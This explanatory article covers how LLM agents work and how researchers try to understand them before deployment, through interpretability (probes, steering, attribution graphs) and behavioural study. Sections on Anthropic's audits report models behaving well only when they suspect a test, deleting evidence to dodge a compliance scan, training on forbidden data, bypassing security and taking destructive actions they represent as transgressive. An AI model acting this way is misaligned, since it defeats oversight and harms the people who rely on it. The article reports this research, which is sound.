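# Understanding LLM Agents Before Deployment and Anticipating Their Effects on Society

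## LLM agents and the call to understand them first

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions and carry out tasks. An LLM agent is an LLM running in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result, and chooses again until it stops. An agent's output can directly issue a refund, delete a file or send a message to a stranger, often with nobody watching, whereas a chatbot only gives text to a person, who decides what to do with it.

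Because agents act, researchers have asked what people should know about an agent before building or using it. In *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents*, a survey from Fudan University in Shanghai, Xi, Chen and colleagues (2023) called on researchers to understand how powerful agents operate before developing them, to anticipate the agents' direct and indirect impacts, and to find ways to regulate their behaviour. They made these demands in two sentences, and nearly every term needs explaining, starting with "agent".

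### From text prediction to action

An LLM works on tokens, numbers that each stand for a word or a piece of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes how probable each possible next token is. Software then picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. Xi and colleagues note that, in a rigorous sense, this is all a language model does. The model is hard to understand because nobody writes the rules it uses to compute the probabilities. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts well and, later, answers well, but it does not produce a readable explanation of the model's method.

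On its own, the model cannot act and keeps nothing from one call to the next. It can act only when other software treats some of its text as commands. This software, called the scaffold, also supplies the model's instructions, tools, memory and permissions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" in nearly the same sense, for the tools and the code that joins them to the model. Bolin (2026) uses the word "harness" in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Xi and colleagues instead compare the LLM to a brain, with modules for perception and action around it. The comparison is useful, but it hides the fact that the model's perception and memory are limited to what the scaffold puts into its input.

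### One refund, step by step

The loop is easiest to follow in a small case. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a test in which an agent serves the simulated customers of an online shop. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle that cost $54.04 and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair from the same order for the cheapest versions. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Davis cannot have both. She will take whichever saves her more, but she wants to hear both figures. A run that ends well goes roughly like this:

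1. **Instructions.** The scaffold assembles the prompt, which is the text the model receives. It contains the shop's policy, a description of each of fifteen tools, and Davis's first message.
2. **Model call.** The scaffold sends the prompt to the model. The model generates either a message for the customer or a request for a tool. Here it generates a request to look up a customer by name and postcode.
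3. **Tool call.** So far the model has only produced a line of text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The scaffold reads that line and runs the corresponding function on the shop's database.
4. **Result.** The function returns Davis's customer number, and the scaffold appends it to the prompt.
5. **Next call.** The scaffold sends the whole lengthened prompt to the model again. Further rounds fetch the order and the prices of cheaper beds and chairs. Then the model generates a message to Davis: the return would bring back $54.04, the exchange would save $41.64, and she can have only one of them.
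6. **Action and stop.** Davis confirms the return. The model generates the only request in the run that changes anything, with the order number, the item number and her credit card as arguments, and the order's status becomes "return requested". When Davis has nothing more to ask, the run is over.

In this test the agent may take at most 30 actions per task. Codex allows more, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in response to a single user message. Codex returns control to the user when the model produces a message instead of another tool call.

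A run's trajectory is the record of its inputs, reasoning text, actions and results. It is the main evidence of what an agent did, but it is not always complete. When the model behind Codex reasons before a tool call, the scaffold receives a readable summary and an encrypted item that only OpenAI's servers can decode. So the person running the agent can have every file from the run and still be unable to read all of the model's reasoning.

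### Where memory, permissions and other agents come in

An agent's memory reaches the model through the prompt. The model in step 5 has Davis's customer number only because the scaffold has sent it again. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for one call, and a long run can fill it. Codex then compacts the conversation by replacing the record so far with a shorter list of items that represents it, and the agent continues from that list. Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025), who surveyed methods for building agents, separate this short-term memory from long-term stores that survive the run and from retrieval, in which the scaffold searches outside documents and pastes what it finds into the prompt. If the shop kept notes on earlier chats with Davis, the scaffold would paste them into the prompt in the same way, along with any errors they contained.

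Some permissions are enforced by code, while others are only written in the prompt and are much weaker. If the model requests a refund to a payment method that is not in Davis's profile, the tool returns an error, whatever the model's reasons. But the rule that Davis must confirm before the agent files a return exists only in the prompt, so the return tool would still run if she had not confirmed. Codex has a similar mixture. Its sandbox, a restricted area that limits file and network access, covers the tool that runs commands on the user's machine, but tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

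Another LLM agent can take the place of the customer or the human staff. One of the shop's tools transfers the customer to a human, and a similar tool could pass the case to a second LLM agent with authority over larger refunds. Luo and colleagues describe groups of agents under a central controller, groups of peers, and hybrids of the two. In τ-bench, OpenAI's GPT-4 plays the customer, following an instruction that the shop's agent never sees. The instruction makes Davis sad, in debt and "very brief". Whatever another agent writes goes into the prompt alongside the shop's own policy, although the shop cannot fully control it.

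All of this makes an agent different from the model inside it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites studies in which agents were often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models were as chatbots. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "scaffold-generalization" for the assumption that an agent's behaviour can be inferred from the bare model's answers. This assumption holds only if behaviour stays the same despite differences in inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing. The paper finds it unsubstantiated, but says the evidence against it is also preliminary. An agent's operational mechanism is therefore best understood as the whole chain of causes, inside the model and around it, that produces the agent's behaviour.

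As of December 2026, the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the complexity of software tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months. Amazon Web Services now sells customer-service agents that process refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

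### The passage in the 2023 survey

Section 6.3.3 of the survey, "Other Potential Risks", covers misuse, unemployment and a "threat to the well-being of the human race". Xi and colleagues make their three demands when discussing this last risk. They argue that as agents evolve, humans, including the developers, might struggle to "comprehend, predict, or reliably control them". Agents that surpassed human intelligence and developed ambitions could try to seize control of the world, like Skynet in the *Terminator* films. Xi and colleagues conclude that researchers must "comprehensively comprehend the operational mechanisms" of such "potent" agents "before their development". They also ask researchers to anticipate the agents' direct and indirect effects and to find ways to regulate what the agents do.

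The passage contains no method, no standard for how much understanding is enough, and no definition of an indirect impact. A direct effect can usefully be defined as a change caused by the agent's own action, such as Davis getting $54.04 back. An indirect effect then results from how others respond to what agents do, as when the shop cuts its service staff or customers share tips on which stories get a refund.

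For the first demand, the survey cites only *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). In that paper, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered very small transformers (the type of network behind most LLMs), partly in the hope of anticipating safety problems in models "that have not yet been built". So Xi and colleagues apparently had the inside of the model in mind when they wrote of operational mechanisms. The paper fits their call for understanding before deployment, but it fits agents less well, because how a refund agent works also depends on a policy document, fifteen tools and a customer.

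A likely forerunner of this demand, cited in the same paragraph of the survey, is *Language Agents in the Digital World* (Yao and Narasimhan, 2023), a blog post by two researchers who later worked on τ-bench. Published two months earlier, it called for "a mechanistic understanding of how these models operate" before "any further action". The post proposed a different response to each of four dangers: guardrails and gradual deployment under human review for unreliable behaviour, regulation for malicious use, education and policy for lost jobs, and understanding the models first for existential risk. Xi and colleagues kept the link between understanding and existential risk, and their word "potent" also limits the demand to powerful agents. Neither text implies that a shop must understand how transformers work before it automates returns. The refund agent is a useful example because it has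 all the parts of a more powerful agent but is small enough to follow.

### Before what?

"Before" can refer to at least three moments, and the evidence available at each is very different.

Before training, the model does not exist, so nobody can run it or examine its internals. People must infer what they know about it from smaller or earlier models and from general regularities.

Between the end of training and the model's first real use, its developer can study its internal activity and run it in mock environments like the simulated shop. The first real use need not be public. A company that lets a new agent edit the company's code has deployed it, even if no customer knows the agent exists, because the agent is acting on real systems.

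The third moment is public release. By then the developer may have records of real work inside the company, which are better evidence than any simulation, but it collected them by taking the risk before it had the understanding that was meant to come first. Release also brings in outside builders. A shop that adds its own policy, tools and customer notes to a finished model creates a new agent, and part of that agent's mechanism did not exist when the developer ran its tests.

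"Before their development" points to the first of the three moments, the strictest. The survey's citation of Elhage and colleagues, who hope to foresee the problems of models not yet built, favours this reading. So does current practice, in which developers train models to use tools and much of the making of an agent happens during training. A milder reading is possible because the survey treats building an agent as equipping an existing LLM with perception and action, so development could be said to start with work on the scaffold. In its paragraph on misuse, the survey sets a later deadline, calling for "stringent regulatory policies" before anyone deploys agents.

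### What counts as understanding

The goal to "comprehensively comprehend" agents has no clear endpoint. A more usable standard is that a person who understands an agent can predict its behaviour in a situation nobody has tried, identify what caused a given behaviour, and deliberately change that behaviour without disrupting the rest. The survey's warning that humans might fail to comprehend, predict or control agents comes close to these three tests. Passing one does not mean passing the others. For example, a shop with ten thousand logged runs can forecast its rate of wrong refunds without knowing what causes them.

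The first test requires specifying whether the predicted behaviour is a capability or a propensity. A capability is something an agent can do when given the task, such as filing a return. A propensity is something it tends to do in a given situation without being told to. Favouring whichever customer complains loudest would be an example. The Singapore Consensus finding about harmful requests concerns propensity, since the underlying model is the same in both cases but complies more readily in one.

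Even within capability, "can do" and "does every time" are far apart. Yao and colleagues measure the gap with two statistics. Run each task $n$ times and let $c$ be the number of successes. Then, averaging over tasks,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\mathbb{E}\left[\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right], \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

Pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of $k$ trials succeeds, and pass^k estimates the chance that all of them do. If an agent succeeds in six out of eight trials on a task, then for $k=2$ pass@k is 27/28, or 96%, and pass^k is 15/28, or 54%. Pass@k is useful to someone who needs only one working solution, while a shop that serves many customers needs pass^k because the agent has to succeed repeatedly.

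In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks in a single trial, but only about a quarter of them in all eight of eight trials. Current agents are much stronger, but the pattern still matters for predicting how agents will perform. If GPT-4o had had the same 61% chance on every task, and the trials had been independent, it would have solved about 2% of the tasks in all eight trials. The actual figure was far higher, which means the agent solved some tasks nearly every time and kept failing others. An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to how the next customer will fare.

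Neither statistic would show whether an agent skips the confirmation. The test compares the final state of the database with the correct one and checks that the agent told Davis both figures. An agent that files her return without asking her breaks the shop's policy but still receives a full score, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. Someone has to read the trajectories to find out how often that happens.

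The second test, naming the cause, is harder than it looks, as τ-bench shows. Yao and colleagues reran the tasks with the policy document removed from the prompt. On a companion set of airline tasks, which have intricate rules on baggage and fare classes, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. On the shop tasks it fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so most of its successes there seem to have come from using the tools with common sense and relying little on the policy. Someone who had only watched the shop runs would probably have named the wrong cause, because the agent seemed to be following the policy.

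The third test would expose that mistake. If the shop added a rule to its policy that goes against common sense, an agent that had been working without relying on the document might well carry on as before. The shop could instead put the rule into the tool's code, so that the tool blocks any return that breaks it. This gives the shop more control without requiring it to understand the model, but it doesn't settle what the agent will do when a return is blocked.

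Which tests are possible also depends on timing. Before training, there is no behaviour to explain or alter, so if the survey's first requirement is read strictly, only prediction remains, and it has to be based on other models.

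## Explaining an agent from inside its model

A developer with a trained model can record every number the model computes during a run, change some of those numbers, and run the same case again. Interpretability research uses this access to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computation. For the refund agent, it would explain what the network computed between Mei Davis's confirmation and the line of text that requested her return. A trajectory cannot show this, because it records only the model's inputs and outputs.

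### Copying a name with two attention heads

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from the 2021 work by Elhage and colleagues that Xi and colleagues cited for their first demand. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so the vector at any position is a running total of the layers' contributions so far. Elhage and colleagues call this total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the total at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

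Information moves between positions only through attention heads, and each attention layer has several of them. If $x_i$ is the vector at position $i$, a head computes

$$A_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\left(x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,x_j\right),\qquad h_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,x_j,$$

and adds $h_i$ to the stream at position $i$. Training sets the four matrices. The first formula scores every position up to $i$ and converts the scores into weights that sum to one, which determine where the head reads. The second determines what it writes, a transformed copy of the vectors at those positions. Because different matrices govern reading and writing, researchers can study them separately.

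Two attention heads in successive layers can together carry out a simple algorithm. In the example sequence "Mei Davis wants a refund. Mei", each word and the full stop count as one token.

1. In the first layer, a head gives nearly all its weight to the position just before its own. At position 2, "Davis", it adds a record that the preceding token was "Mei".
2. In the next layer, a second head, at position 7, compares the token there, "Mei", with those records. Position 2 gets most of the weight because its record matches.
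3. The second head copies the token at position 2 into the stream at position 7, which makes "Davis" the likely next token.

Elhage and colleagues call the second head an induction head. The refund agent has to do something similar when it copies Davis's order number, which was not in its training data, from a tool's result into its next request.

For this one behaviour, the explanation nearly passes all three tests of understanding (prediction, cause and control). The copying should work for any repeated pair, even random tokens that never occurred together in training, and disabling either head should stop it. But Elhage and colleagues got this clear an explanation from models with at most two layers and only attention heads. Ordinary transformers also contain MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process each position separately and are much harder to analyse.

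### Features

An MLP layer consists of thousands of artificial neurons. Most of them respond to several unrelated things, so researchers can't explain the layer by working out what each neuron responds to. The usual explanation for this overlap is superposition, meaning that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them.

A sparse dictionary is an attempt to undo the mixing. Researchers train a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each vector $x$ from inside the model as

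$$x\approx b+\sum_k f_k(x)\,d_k .$$

Each direction $d_k$ is a feature, and $f_k(x)\ge 0$ is how strongly it is active. Training penalises both approximation error and total activity, so only a few features are active on any one token. This tends to give each feature a meaning that people can name by reading the passages that activate it most and the output words it makes more likely. In Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report released with the model in September 2025, a feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" is active on false statements and invented terms and promotes words like "fraud".

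A dictionary shows which features are active, where, and how strongly. An active feature may cause what the model does next, but testing this requires changing the feature and observing the result.

### Attribution graphs and the starving rabbit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gets from a list of active features to a chain of causes by using a partial substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the time Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. The substitute replaces the MLP layers with 30 million features. Researchers can then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output for a given prompt. They discard weak contributions and group features of similar meaning by hand, which produces a diagram called an attribution graph. Because the graph describes the substitute, they treat it as a hypothesis about the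 original model and test it by suppressing or adding features in the original.

When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed Dallas features activating Texas features, which combined with capital features to produce "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

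In their best-known experiment, Haiku received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the couplet with a line ending in "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line, which suggests that it planned the rhyme rather than improvising until the last word. Suppressing those features at the line break and activating one for "green" changed the likely last word, but the same change at any other token had no effect. The planned word also shaped the words before it, since suppressing "rabbit" led the model to produce a different transition that suited "habit". When Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time.

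This is strong evidence about cause and control for the prompts studied, but not about prediction, because researchers draw the graph for a prompt the model has already answered. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the model had not planned in the other poems or the dictionary lacked the right features. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares several language models and describes planning circuits similar to Haiku's, so this kind of planning is not unique to Haiku.

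Lindsey and colleagues' graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. The graphs leave out whatever the features fail to reproduce. They also don't explain why each attention head attends where it does, because the method takes that as given. This gap in explaining attention is serious for agents, since much of their work is finding the relevant line in a long policy or tool result.

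Lindsey and colleagues reply that their cases are existence proofs, and that the value of such a method, like that of a microscope, depends on what people discover with it. This is a fair defence of the research, but it is little help to someone who has to approve a particular agent, because that agent's worst behaviour may lie among the other three quarters of prompts.

Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and another that works out its last digit. But when asked how it got 95, it described carrying the one. The reasoning text in an agent's trajectory can be just as wrong about the computation that produced the action.

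### Probes and steering on the web

A linear probe takes far less work than a graph. Researchers collect internal vectors from many cases, label each case, and fit a classifier $\hat p=\sigma(w^\top x+b)$, where $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability. The probe measures whether a property can be read from the model's activity at a given layer and token. It can pass a limited version of the prediction test, on cases like those it was trained on. It does not establish a cause, because later layers may never use the information in the vector. Steering tests for a causal effect by replacing $x$ with $x+\alpha v$ during a run, where $v$ is a chosen direction and $\alpha$ a strength. If behaviour changes, the direction can influence it. To pass the control test, steering must also leave good behaviour intact.

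*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) tests all these methods on a single fault in a web agent. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. On each live web page, it received a list of available actions and had to choose one, but 32.6% of the 2,071 actions it chose were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on CarMax, it tried to type into a search box that was not on the list.

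A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted these errors before the agent had produced a word, with an AUC of 0.80. This means the probe would score a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen valid action 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Steering along a probe's direction corrected as many as 85% of the errors but turned 7% of the valid actions into errors. If those rates held for all the actions, the share of invalid ones would fall from about 33% to about 10%, and steering would have caused roughly half of the remaining errors.

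The search for a mechanism was less successful. Aghzal and colleagues strengthened and weakened many combinations of attention heads and MLP layers, and the best combination corrected 8.9% of the errors. Altering single components produced invalid actions, but these were garbled strings, whereas the natural errors named plausible buttons that did not exist. The researchers also could not trace the agent's choice to one part of the prompt. Scrambling the action list changed the choice only when the agent had no other source for it. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before and could find it in the record of its actions.

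The probe also became much less accurate, and the steering lost much of its effect, when the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a structured data format. The probe had apparently learned to detect the prompt's layout as well as the tendency to invent things. The agent's developers could therefore forecast and reduce the fault without knowing why it occurred, as long as the format stayed the same.

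### Goals, plans and choices that ignore them

Other work looks for the components of planning inside agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines an LLM agent that has to reach a goal square on a grid. Probes recovered a coarse map from the agent's internal activity, along with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and plans several moves long. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map. When the model reasoned in text before moving, its internal activity shifted from spatial information towards the choice of the next move. These findings help explain the agent's behaviour, but the paper notes that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

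However, an agent might not follow a plan that can be read from inside its model. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained probes to rank an agent's options by how much each would help. On a five-by-five grid, the correct ranking depended on how many steps to the goal would remain after each move, given the obstacles found so far. In a simulated web shop, it depended on how well the purchases that followed each click matched the shopper's request. The agents were three open models of modest size, and they often got stuck. The smallest alternated between two moves at some point in 81% of its grid runs.

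The probes often ranked the options correctly when the agent chose badly. On the grid, this happened in 34% to 58% of the situations tested, depending on the model, while the reverse, a good choice with a wrong ranking, happened in under 2%. In the shop, the figures were about 40% to 44% and 8% to 13%. The probe also ranked moves correctly where the agent had to take a detour, which a simple estimate of distance gets wrong. This is the researchers' best answer to the objection that the probe computes the ranking itself from the map, since a linear classifier has little capacity to calculate detours.

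Steering along the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects, as one would expect if the probe tracked a correlate of the agent's choice. To find a better direction, the researchers took pairs of cases in which the value of the options differed, fitted how the model's activity changed with that value, and added the fitted change during the run. This moved the agent's choices more reliably, and in the web shop it raised the largest model's average reward from 0.358 to 0.452 out of 1. The result supports the worry that a probe may find only a correlate, and also the usual reply that researchers should intervene before they call anything a cause.

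All these agents are far weaker than the leading ones of 2026, partly because outside researchers can only look inside models whose weights are public. Most evidence about the internals of the strongest agents comes from the companies that build them.

### Suppressing the signs of a test

The most detailed published example is Anthropic's examination of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company believes was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. During training, the model increasingly remarked that scenarios looked like tests. Models rarely misbehave after making such remarks, so the tests might have made the model seem better behaved than it was. Counting the remarks would not settle whether they had, because a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, called evaluation awareness, can also affect its behaviour without appearing in the text.

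Anthropic first compared the finished model with a snapshot taken late in its training. It trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and looked for features whose activity had grown most on tests of misbehaviour. Several of these features concerned fakery and fiction, including one for "fake or suspicious content". Feature activity had hardly changed on ordinary documents.

The researchers then assembled 14 directions that might represent the model's suspicion that it was being tested. Ten were features, and the other four came from subtraction, for instance subtracting the model's activity on "The following is a real scenario" from its activity on "The following is a fictional scenario". They suppressed one direction at a time, at every token, and gave the model 100 artificial scenarios in which an agent has a chance to do something wrong.

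With nothing suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test in over 80% of the scenarios and misbehaved in none. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention a test much less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, mostly in 1% to 5% of scenarios and at most in 8% or 9%. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% with nothing suppressed. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten randomly chosen features at the same strength. Mentions of a test fell by less and the model never misbehaved, so disturbing the network does not by itself explain the result.

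In one scenario, the model plays an assistant that has leaked a company's techniques to students. A compliance scan is coming, and during a maintenance window the assistant could delete the evidence without leaving a log entry. Normally, the model refused and said it would be open about the situation. With one of the testing directions suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Its normal answer had not mentioned a test, which suggests that an unspoken suspicion of a test had contributed to the refusal.

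The effect depended heavily on the scenarios. On 50 prompts that invited the model to sabotage research, misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent. In some cases this was a single run, which could easily be chance. On scenarios about financial crime, it stayed at zero. In longer simulated conversations led by another model, suppressing "fake or suspicious content" led Sonnet 4.5 to train a system on user data marked "Do Not Use", while stating that this broke the rules. When the model misbehaved in these conversations, it was usually by following harmful instructions. The researchers found no sign that it was pursuing hidden goals or trying to fool them, though they stress that their search could not rule this out.

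Anthropic also checked whether the features' activity is related to behaviour when nobody manipulates it. It collected ten responses to each of the 100 original scenarios, using the earlier snapshot because the finished model mentioned testing in too many of its responses. Among the snapshot's responses that didn't mention testing, the features' activity separated good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance.

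The experiment therefore does well on control, moderately on cause and badly on prediction. Even the control was rough, since the researchers tuned the strength of the intervention by hand and discarded garbled answers. The model deleted the files without visibly reasoning about it, so the intervention may have impaired its thinking as well as reduced its suspicion. The direction could also mix suspicion with something closer to ethics, although the researchers think this unlikely because the sentences they subtracted do not refer to good or bad conduct. They say they do not know the underlying mechanism. The result is still useful, because reading the original transcripts could not have shown that some of the good behaviour depended on signs of a test.

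### Internal evidence in later releases

Anthropic concluded from the audit that it needed more realistic tests, and recommended examining models' internals before every frontier release. Its later system cards include such examinations. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, an automated system searched training transcripts for unusually strong feature activity and found cases of manipulation and bypassed security. In one case, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active when the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. The label describes the texts that activate the feature and does not show that the model feels guilt.

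In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicated awareness "that these actions are transgressive". If the model already represents an action as forbidden and takes it anyway, explaining the rule again may not help much, just as better rankings would not have helped the grid agents.

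It is hard to establish how much such findings affect a decision to release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 puts its analyses of internals under the reliability of the alignment assessment, so they mainly show how far to trust the behavioural tests. The card raises the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing a series of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

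For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scored it. In 43% of transcripts, the judge found a connection between internal signs that the model suspected a test and a concrete choice it made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of in what direction, or by how much, suspecting a test changes the model's behaviour. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment did attempt such an estimate, and without one a reader cannot tell whether 43% is alarming.

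### Long runs and models that do not exist yet

An attribution graph traces how a model arrived at one token of one response, but the important decision in an agent's run may form gradually over many calls to the model. Researchers often locate a cause by copying internal activity from one run into another that differs in a single respect. This is hard to do with agents because their runs quickly stop being comparable. When Aghzal and colleagues removed the valid action their web agent had chosen, the agent invented an action in only 38% of cases, and the two runs diverged after a single step.

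To solve this problem, they propose test cases in which the true cause of a failure is known, feature dictionaries trained on agents' trajectories instead of ordinary text, and ways of finding the step at which an agent commits to a plan. They found no useful features for their own agent with a dictionary trained on ordinary text. Anthropic's automated searches do cover whole transcripts, but they flag suspicious moments without explaining them.

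These methods need a trained model, so they also fall short of the strictest reading of the survey's requirement. One partial answer is universality, the hypothesis that the same features and circuits recur in different models. If it holds, what researchers learn from today's models will apply to some extent to the next ones. Aghzal and colleagues consider it an open question whether a planning circuit found in a web agent would also appear in a coding agent. Developers can also examine snapshots of a model during training, as Anthropic did when it traced the growth of the features for fakery. This comes too late to count as foresight, but developers can still change the training in response to what they find.

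The developer's probe can also become unreliable after training. A shop may cause this without noticing by listing its tools in a new format, and if it uses the model through an API, it cannot see the internal activity it would need to train another probe.

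## Explaining an agent from its tools, setting and partners

Even without access to a model's internals, a shop can change almost everything around it, including the policy, the tools, the limit on actions and the second agent that approves large refunds. It can then rerun the same cases and compare the results. Many researchers study agents this way because they doubt that anyone can work out an agent's behaviour from its model alone.

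### Four questions from the study of animals

This view is older than LLM agents. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian et al., 2019) proposed studying algorithms as biologists study animals, by observing and experimenting on them in the settings where they operate. Part of the reason was that companies keep the code and training data of widely used systems secret, so outsiders see only inputs and outputs. Even for people who have the source code, it can be a poor guide to the output, because an algorithm's behaviour depends on the people and other algorithms it interacts with, and the algorithm may change its own environment as it runs.

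The proposal borrows its structure from Nikolaas Tinbergen, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1973 for founding ethology, the study of animal behaviour. Tinbergen distinguished four questions about any behaviour, such as a bird's song. Suppose the refund agent tends to offer store credit before it mentions money back. The four questions then become:

- Mechanism: what produces the offer in a particular chat? The answer includes the prompt and the tools as well as the network.
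- Development: how did this agent acquire the habit? It could come from training, from an example in the prompt, or from stored notes on earlier chats.
- Function: what does the habit do for the people who run the agent? If store credit saves money, shops will keep agents that offer it, and rivals will copy them.
- Evolution: what did the agent inherit from earlier systems? A software vendor may have written the prompt years ago for a different trade, and hundreds of shops may have reused it.

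Interpretability mostly addresses mechanism, and only the part inside the network. Function and evolution also matter for making a change last. A shop can delete the store-credit habit from its prompt, but if the habit is profitable, it may return in the vendor's next template. Rahwan and colleagues similarly note that maximising engagement on social media may increase political polarisation, but a site that stops doing so may go out of business.

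### Behavioural science for LLM agents

*AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to LLM agents and contrasts it with what it calls the model-centric view. Researchers who take the model-centric view treat a model as a fixed function and explain it through its architecture, training and representations. Those who take the behavioural view treat an agent as a partly opaque entity acting in a setting, and use psychology, economics and sociology to predict and shape what it does there. The paper compares the model to a brain, which "enables but does not determine" action.

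This claim is too strong if taken literally. The scaffold influences the model only through the model's input, so the model and the complete prompt together fix the probability of every next token. But nobody has the complete prompt in advance. By the tenth call, it contains the customer's replies to the agent's earlier messages and the results of the agent's earlier database queries. To predict the agent's behaviour, even a researcher who understood the network perfectly would still need to know Mei Davis and the shop's stock. Zhang, Feng and colleagues themselves present behavioural study as a complement to work on internals.

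*AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda that grew out of a workshop held in 2025, adds a method from economics. Economists infer what people want from what they choose, without claiming to describe the thinking behind the choice. Researchers can do the same with an agent by giving it many decisions about sharing money with a partner and finding the weight $w$ for which its choices look most like attempts to maximise

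$$(1-w)\,u_{\text{self}}+w\,u_{\text{partner}}.$$

For a refund agent, the two payoffs could be the shop's money and the customer's. The result is an "as-if" objective, which summarizes many observations in one number and yields predictions for new cases that the shop can then check. It does not show that the network contains that goal. An estimate from small refunds may not hold for large ones.

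### Assigning a behaviour to a layer

A shop that finds its agent behaving badly has to decide what to change. *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and Sun, 2026) proposes first tracing the behaviour to one of two layers. The foundational computational layer covers architecture, memory, attention and the representation of information, and it limits what the agent can do. The behavioural modulation layer covers whatever shapes how the agent uses its abilities, from its role to the law. The test is to vary the modulation layer and see whether the behaviour changes. A change suggests that the source is in that layer, while no change suggests a foundational source.

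Take a refund agent that bends the policy for customers who complain loudly. The modulation layer has four levels, and the shop can try a change at each:

1. At the individual level, it rewrites the agent's role from "keep customers happy" to "apply the policy".
2. At the level of social interaction, it has a second agent approve exceptions after seeing the facts of the order but not the complaint.
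3. At the structural level, it stops judging the agent by customer ratings, or makes the refund tool reject ineligible orders.
4. At the systemic level, it tests the agent under a platform rule that requires a written reason for every exception.

If the favouritism disappears with the new role, the shop has a simple remedy. If it persists through every change, it more likely comes from the model's training, and the shop may need a different model. Blocking ineligible refunds would prevent those payments, but the agent might still offer loud customers the better of two permitted options. Zhang, Zhang and Sun call this kind of result superficial alignment, meaning that the output satisfies a rule while the source of the distortion remains. They give the example of a clinical agent that serves some groups of patients worse than others. If the model represents those patients poorly, an instruction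 to treat everyone equally will not improve its representations.

The framework is conceptual, and how much a behaviour's persistence reveals depends on the range of changes tested. If nobody varied a misleading tool description, its effect would look like a fault in the model. The layers also overlap, since the context window appears under memory in the foundational layer and context length under resources in the modulation layer. Finally, a behaviour may require a particular model in a particular scaffold. Zhang, Zhang and Sun allow for such interactions, but identifying them requires an experiment that varies both the model and the scaffold, because the framework's rule has only two outcomes, persist or shift.

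### Same model, different scaffold

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. On some benchmarks, they ran the same models in both a generalist scaffold, which had the same tools and prompts everywhere, and a scaffold designed for the task. The specialised scaffold was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing research papers and in 11 of 12 on fixing software, but the generalist was usually cheaper.

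In a comparison on live websites, Claude models did better with BrowserUse, which automates a browser, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. The two-layer rule would miss this interaction. Neither scaffold is better in general, and a ranking of the models depends on which scaffold they all use.

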